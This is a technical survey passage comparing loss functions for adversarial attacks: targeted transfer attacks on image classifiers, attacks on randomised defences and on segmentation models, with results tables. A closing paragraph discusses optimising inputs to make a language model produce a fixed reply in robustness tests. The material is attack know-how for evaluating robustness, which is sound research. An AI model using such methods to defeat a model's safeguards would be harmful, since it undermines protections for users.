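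Temperature changes both how fast the gradient shrinks and how much weight each rival gets, so these results can't show which matters more. Dividing each gradient by its length before adding it to the momentum sum would isolate the effect of the weights.

The best temperature depends on the source model, and on VGG-16 it is well above 5. Weng and colleagues recommend the margin method if only one is used, because it adjusts automatically. The angle method fails almost completely on VGG-16, and they do not explain why. On ResNet-50, the better methods differ by only about a point, which is small for a test on 1,000 images, even averaged over five runs.

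Here too, the number of iterations can reverse the ranking. When attacks with second-ranked targets were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, ordinary cross-entropy succeeded 73.4% of the time after 20 iterations, compared with 66.1% for T = 20. After 300 iterations, ordinary cross-entropy reached 81.2%, T = 20 reached 83.0%, and T = 5 reached 92.0%.

### The logit of the true class

*On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) revisits the three losses that Zhao and colleagues compared. It applies a simple transformation to the logits before computing the loss, to counter both the fading gradient of cross-entropy and the growing gradient of Po+Trip. It reports that this step alone considerably improves targeted transfer.

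The paper also finds a weakness in the plain logit loss, which can raise the true class's logit along with the target's. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 1 and the true class's by 2. An attack using the plain logit loss would brighten the pixel, even though the target would fall further behind. Relative cross-entropy barely helps, since it gives the true class a weight of only 1/K. The paper's Balanced Logit Loss takes both logits into account.

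This seems to conflict with a result from Zhao and colleagues, who found that Carlini and Wagner's margin loss transferred much worse than the plain logit loss. They suggested that lowering other classes' logits interferes with raising the target's. Both findings may hold. The margin loss lowers the highest logit among the non-target classes, and late in an attack that logit may belong to a class similar to the target, such as another breed of dog. Features that lower the similar class's logit may then lower the target's as well. The true class is usually less similar to the target, so suppressing it should reduce the target's logit less.

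### Combining the loss with other changes

A constant gradient can be a drawback when an attack has a second objective. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a term that makes the features of the whole image and of a part of it more similar, but the term helped only slightly alongside the plain logit loss. The paper attributes this to the logit being unbounded while the similarity is bounded. The steps themselves, though, depend on the relative size of the two gradients. Cross-entropy's gradient shrinks during the attack, which gives the second term more influence, whereas the plain logit loss's gradient stays the same size.

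Improving other parts of the attack also narrows the gap in success rates between losses. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) fine-tunes finished adversarial examples and averages them over the fine-tuning steps. This raised the success rate of cross-entropy examples transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 from 11.3% to 50.3%. Weaker attacks generally gained more. For examples transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the success rate with cross-entropy rose from 44.9% to 66.3%, while the plain logit loss gained only about ten percent.

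*Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient* (2025) changes the optimisation more thoroughly. It makes targeted and untargeted examples side by side and uses the untargeted gradients to hinder the targeted attack, so that the targeted perturbation has to become more robust. A further term pushes the image deep into the target class's region and away from the other classes. Any gain comes from all these changes combined, so it doesn't show which of the simpler losses is best.

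### Transfer and the robustness of a known model

A loss that transfers well need not be the best one for measuring a known model's robustness. In Zhang and colleagues' targeted test with all three aids, cross-entropy succeeded on 100% of images on ResNet-50 itself and relative cross-entropy on 98.9%, although the latter transferred far better. (Without the aids the order was reversed, at 92.4% and 98.3%.)

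The target class's logit alone doesn't show whether an attack has succeeded, because the true class's logit may rise just as much. The difference z_t − z_y measures progress towards the boundary between the two classes, but a loss of this kind did poorly in Zhao and colleagues' transfer tests.

A low transfer rate does not show that a model is robust. After 300 iterations, adversarial examples made on VGG-16 with cross-entropy caused DenseNet-121 to choose the target class on only 0.1% of images. When Zhang and colleagues included DenseNet-121 among the source models, the cross-entropy attack succeeded on it every time.

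## Random models and models with many outputs

Some defences are randomised, so the same image can get different labels on different passes. Segmentation models give every pixel its own label. In both cases, the attacker adds up many gradients before taking one step. A sign step ignores the length of the total gradient, but longer individual gradients still contribute more to that total.

### What to average when the model is random

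A random transformation defence blurs, crops or otherwise alters an image at random before classifying it. It does this several times, averages the probabilities and picks the class with the highest average. An attacker can't average over every possible transformation, but can sample n passes at each step and average one of three things:

- the losses, by computing L for each pass and taking the mean
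- the probabilities, by computing L once from the mean probabilities
- the logits, by computing L once from the mean logits.

If the loss is linear in the logits, averaging the losses gives the same result as computing the loss on the averaged logits. One such loss is z_t − z_y, the lead of a fixed wrong class t over the correct class y. Its gradient, averaged over n random passes, is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true average loss.

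Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, claim the same advantage for the margin loss, which they call the linear loss. But the margin is linear only while the same class has the highest logit among the wrong classes. Suppose one wrong class leads the true class by 2 and another trails it by 2, and the two swap places in the next pass. The margin is 2 in each pass, but the margin of the mean logits is 0.

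With cross-entropy, it matters whether the attack averages the probabilities before or after computing the loss, even when there is only one wrong class. Suppose the true class has probability 0.99 in one pass and 0.03 in another at a first point. The mean is 0.51, so the model is right, but the two losses average 1.76. At a second point the probability is 0.45 in both passes, so the model is wrong, and the average loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximizes the average loss would choose the first point. Cross-entropy computed from the mean probabilities is 0.67 at the first point and 0.80 at the second, which ranks them correctly.

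The difference comes from how much each pass contributes to the gradient. With one wrong class, the gradient of its lead gets these weights:

| Probability of the true class in the pass | Averaging losses | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The second column omits a positive factor shared by all passes. Averaging losses gives the most weight to passes in which the model is already wrong, while averaging probabilities favours those in which it is undecided. Averaging logits weights all passes equally, but a few very confident passes can dominate the mean. If the true class leads by 10 in one pass and trails by 2 in two others, it leads by 2 on average, but its mean probability is 0.41, so a defence that averages probabilities gets the image wrong. The attacker therefore has to judge success by the rule the defence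 uses to combine passes.

An unbiased gradient estimate can still have the wrong sign. If a derivative is 10 in a tenth of all passes and −1 in the rest, its mean is 0.1, but a single pass gives a negative sign 90% of the time. The average of ten passes has the correct sign about 65% of the time.

### Results on random defences

Sitawarin and colleagues compared these options on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ε = 16/255. They had tuned the defence's transformations to make it as robust as possible. With ten passes per step, the attacks left these robust accuracies:

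| Attack | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, averaging losses | 82.34% | 73.36% | 71.70% |
| Cross-entropy, averaging probabilities | 82.37% | 71.05% | 65.06% |
| Margin, averaging logits | 80.67% | 66.11% | 58.26% |

The first row isn't a fair test of the loss because that attack applied the transformations in a new random order in every pass, while the other two kept one order for all the passes in a step. In a separate test, fixing the order lowered accuracy under the first attack from 70.79% to 51.44%, a larger change than the difference between any two rows above.

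The last two rows share the same set-up but differ in both the loss and the quantity averaged. The margin attack is 6.8 points stronger after 800 steps. Sitawarin and colleagues report that cross-entropy on the mean logits was also among the strongest attacks, which suggests that averaging logits helped more than replacing cross-entropy.

They explain the ranking by the variance of the gradient. They measure how much the sign of each derivative varies across single passes, with 0 meaning that the sign never changes and about 1 meaning that it is as random as a coin toss. The variance was 0.97 for the first attack and 0.94 once the order was fixed. If all derivatives behaved alike, the more common sign would appear in about 59% and 62% of passes respectively. The margin had the lowest variance of the three attacks in the table.

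Variance can't be the whole explanation. With a single pass there is nothing to average, so cross-entropy has the same gradient under all three options, and this measure can't distinguish them. More passes should also reduce the noise, but going from 5 to 20 passes at 200 steps strengthened only the margin attack. Accuracy fell from 70.67% to 62.48% under that attack and rose slightly, from 74.81% to 76.06%, under the first attack.

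The search method mattered even more than the loss. The strongest attack, which left only 6.34% accuracy, combined the margin loss, an optimiser with several momentum terms, and a change to the gradient that favours the network's skip connections (shortcuts around its layers). The same loss and gradient change without momentum left 51% accuracy, and the new optimiser alone left 23%.

AutoAttack, averaging over ten passes, reduced accuracy only from 89.04% on unaltered images to 85.46%. Its attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which may happen by chance on a random model. The attacker needs an image that the model gets wrong on average.

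Croce and Hein found cross-entropy slightly better than DLR on randomised defences, and give this as one reason for keeping it in AutoAttack. Cross-entropy was more effective in all nine comparisons. On the JEM-0 model with ε = 8/255, it reduced accuracy to 7.19%, compared with 12.63% for DLR.

But six of the nine comparisons provide little evidence about randomness. For these, Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 without averaging, because its random component had little influence, and reused the resulting images on two related models, at two values of ε. In the other three, they averaged 20 gradients per step, and cross-entropy led by 0.6, 1.8 and 2.8 points. Two of these three used only 1,000 images.

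These results are consistent with the margin's success on Imagenette. DLR's denominator varies from pass to pass, so the loss isn't linear even when the ranking of the classes is fixed.

### Why summed cross-entropy wastes effort in segmentation

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or sky, to every pixel. The attacker tries to make as many of these labels wrong as possible with one change to the image. The simplest attack maximizes the sum of the cross-entropy over all pixels.

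An attack on a single label can stop once the label is wrong, but a segmentation attack continues after some pixels are wrong, and those pixels still contribute to the gradient. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) shows that the length of a pixel's gradient with respect to its logits is always between 1 and 1.42 times 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the pixel's true class. The gradient for a pixel with p_y = 0.01 is therefore roughly a hundred times as long as for one with p_y = 0.99.

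Suppose one pixel is misclassified, with p_y = 0.01, and another is correctly classified, with p_y = 0.6, and each has a single rival class. Increasing one colour value in the image raises the rival's logit lead by 1 per unit at the misclassified pixel and lowers it by 2 per unit at the other. The derivative of the summed cross-entropy is 0.99 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.19, so PGD increases the value. This pushes the misclassified pixel further from its true class and makes the correctly classified pixel harder to flip.

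Attacks therefore need many steps. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested a published adversarially trained model on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. They measured mean intersection over union (mIoU), which for each class divides the correctly labelled pixels by all pixels that belong to the class or receive its label, then averages over the classes. The model's mIoU fell from 28.46% after 10 steps of PGD to 10.51% after 100.

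### Reweighting the pixels

SegPGD weights the correct and wrong pixels differently:

L = (1 − λ)/N · Σ_(correct) CE_i + λ/N · Σ_(wrong) CE_i, where λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

N is the number of pixels, t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At the first step λ is 0, so only correctly classified pixels count toward the loss. By the last step λ is almost one half, so correct and misclassified pixels have almost equal weight, as in ordinary cross-entropy. Gu and colleagues found that keeping λ at 0 worked less well, because the misclassified pixels that the attack ignores can become correct again. On eight models, SegPGD left a lower mIoU than PGD with the same number of steps.

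The schedule soon restores the influence of confidently wrong pixels. A wrong pixel with p_y = 0.01 outweighs a correct pixel with p_y = 0.99 after 2% of the steps, and a correct pixel with p_y = 0.6 after about 58%.

Croce and colleagues propose a masked cross-entropy, which simply gives wrong pixels a weight of zero:

L_MCE = CE if the pixel is correct, and 0 otherwise

The masked loss drops whenever a pixel becomes misclassified, so APGD would treat this progress as a failed step. The attack therefore applies the mask only when computing the gradient, and APGD monitors the unmasked loss.

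A second version divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. It is designed to lower mIoU, which can't exceed the average of the per-class accuracies. Lowering that average therefore limits mIoU too, so this upper bound helps the attacker, unlike the one Robey and colleagues objected to.

Their third loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities p and the label e_y, which has 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

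L_JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(e_y ‖ m), where m = (p + e_y)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. By their derivation, the gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by

½ · p_y · log(1 + 1/p_y)

This weight goes to zero as p_y does, so confidently wrong pixels lose their influence, while pixels that have only just flipped keep some.

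Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, make the weighting adjustable with the Tsallis cross-entropy:

L_q = (1 − p_y^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y^(1−q). As q approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and lower values of q shift weight towards pixels that the model classifies correctly with high confidence. At q = 0 the loss is 1 − p_y. Averaging 1 − p_y over random passes instead of pixels gives the same sign steps as cross-entropy on the mean probabilities.

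For pixels with one rival class, the losses weight the gradient of the rival's lead as follows. Only the ratios within a row affect a sign step:

| Loss | p_y = 0.99 (right) | p_y = 0.6 (right) | p_y = 0.4 (wrong) | p_y = 0.01 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.008 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
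| Jensen–Shannon | 0.003 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

### Results on segmentation models

Croce and colleagues compared their losses with SegPGD and CosPGD, which weights each pixel's cross-entropy by the similarity between its scores and its label. On one of their own robust models for Pascal VOC, 300 steps left the following pixel accuracy and mIoU, compared with 92.7% and 75.9% before the attack:

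| Attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 89.0% / 65.6% | 77.8% / 47.3% | 56.6% / 26.4% |
| SegPGD | 88.7% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 41.4% | 45.3% / 15.8% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 88.7% / 64.9% | 73.9% / 41.3% | 38.6% / 15.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2% / 65.9% | 74.0% / 40.6% | 31.5% / 10.3% |
| Masked, balanced by class | 90.4% / 67.4% | 77.4% / 38.4% | 36.9% / 6.7% |

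The best loss depends on the radius ε. Croce and colleagues suggest that with a small ε, many misclassified pixels stay close to the decision boundary and become correct again if the attack masks them, which favours the Jensen–Shannon loss. With a large ε, misclassified pixels are usually far past the boundary, so the attack can safely mask them. Taking the worst result for each image over their three losses lowered accuracy at 12/255 to 28.1%, but used three times as many steps.

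The table overstates what the new losses alone achieve, because SegPGD and CosPGD ran with plain PGD, while the new losses ran with APGD and a radius schedule that starts at twice the allowed value and then shrinks. In a separate test with a fixed number of steps, that schedule strengthened the attack for almost every loss, especially at 12/255, where the new losses have their largest lead.

Matyasko and colleagues removed this difference by running every loss with APGD, the shrinking radius, 300 steps and one random start. They found that no single q was best across datasets, models and radii, so their attack starts with q below 0 and raises it towards 1. This attack had the best average rank among the losses they compared, including SegPGD, Jensen–Shannon and masked cross-entropy. The optimiser can't explain the differences between losses, since it was the same for all of them, but an average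 rank doesn't show how large those differences are.

The best order for attacking pixels is still an open question. TsallisPGD first concentrates on pixels the model classifies correctly with high confidence. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead start with pixels they judge sensitive based on the model's confidence, then spread the attack to more confident ones.

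### Language models

A language model also produces many outputs, since it writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some robustness tests measure how likely an altered input can make one fixed reply. The negative logarithm of that likelihood is the sum of the cross-entropies of the reply's tokens, so this is a targeted cross-entropy objective. It can count a failure when the model begins with the expected words but continues harmlessly, and it can miss a harmful answer given in different words. Long replies also have tiny probabilities. If each of 20 tokens has probability 0.5, the whole reply has a probability of about one in a million. A low likelihood for one reply is therefore weak evidence of safety, and an evaluator needs to judge the replies the model gives.
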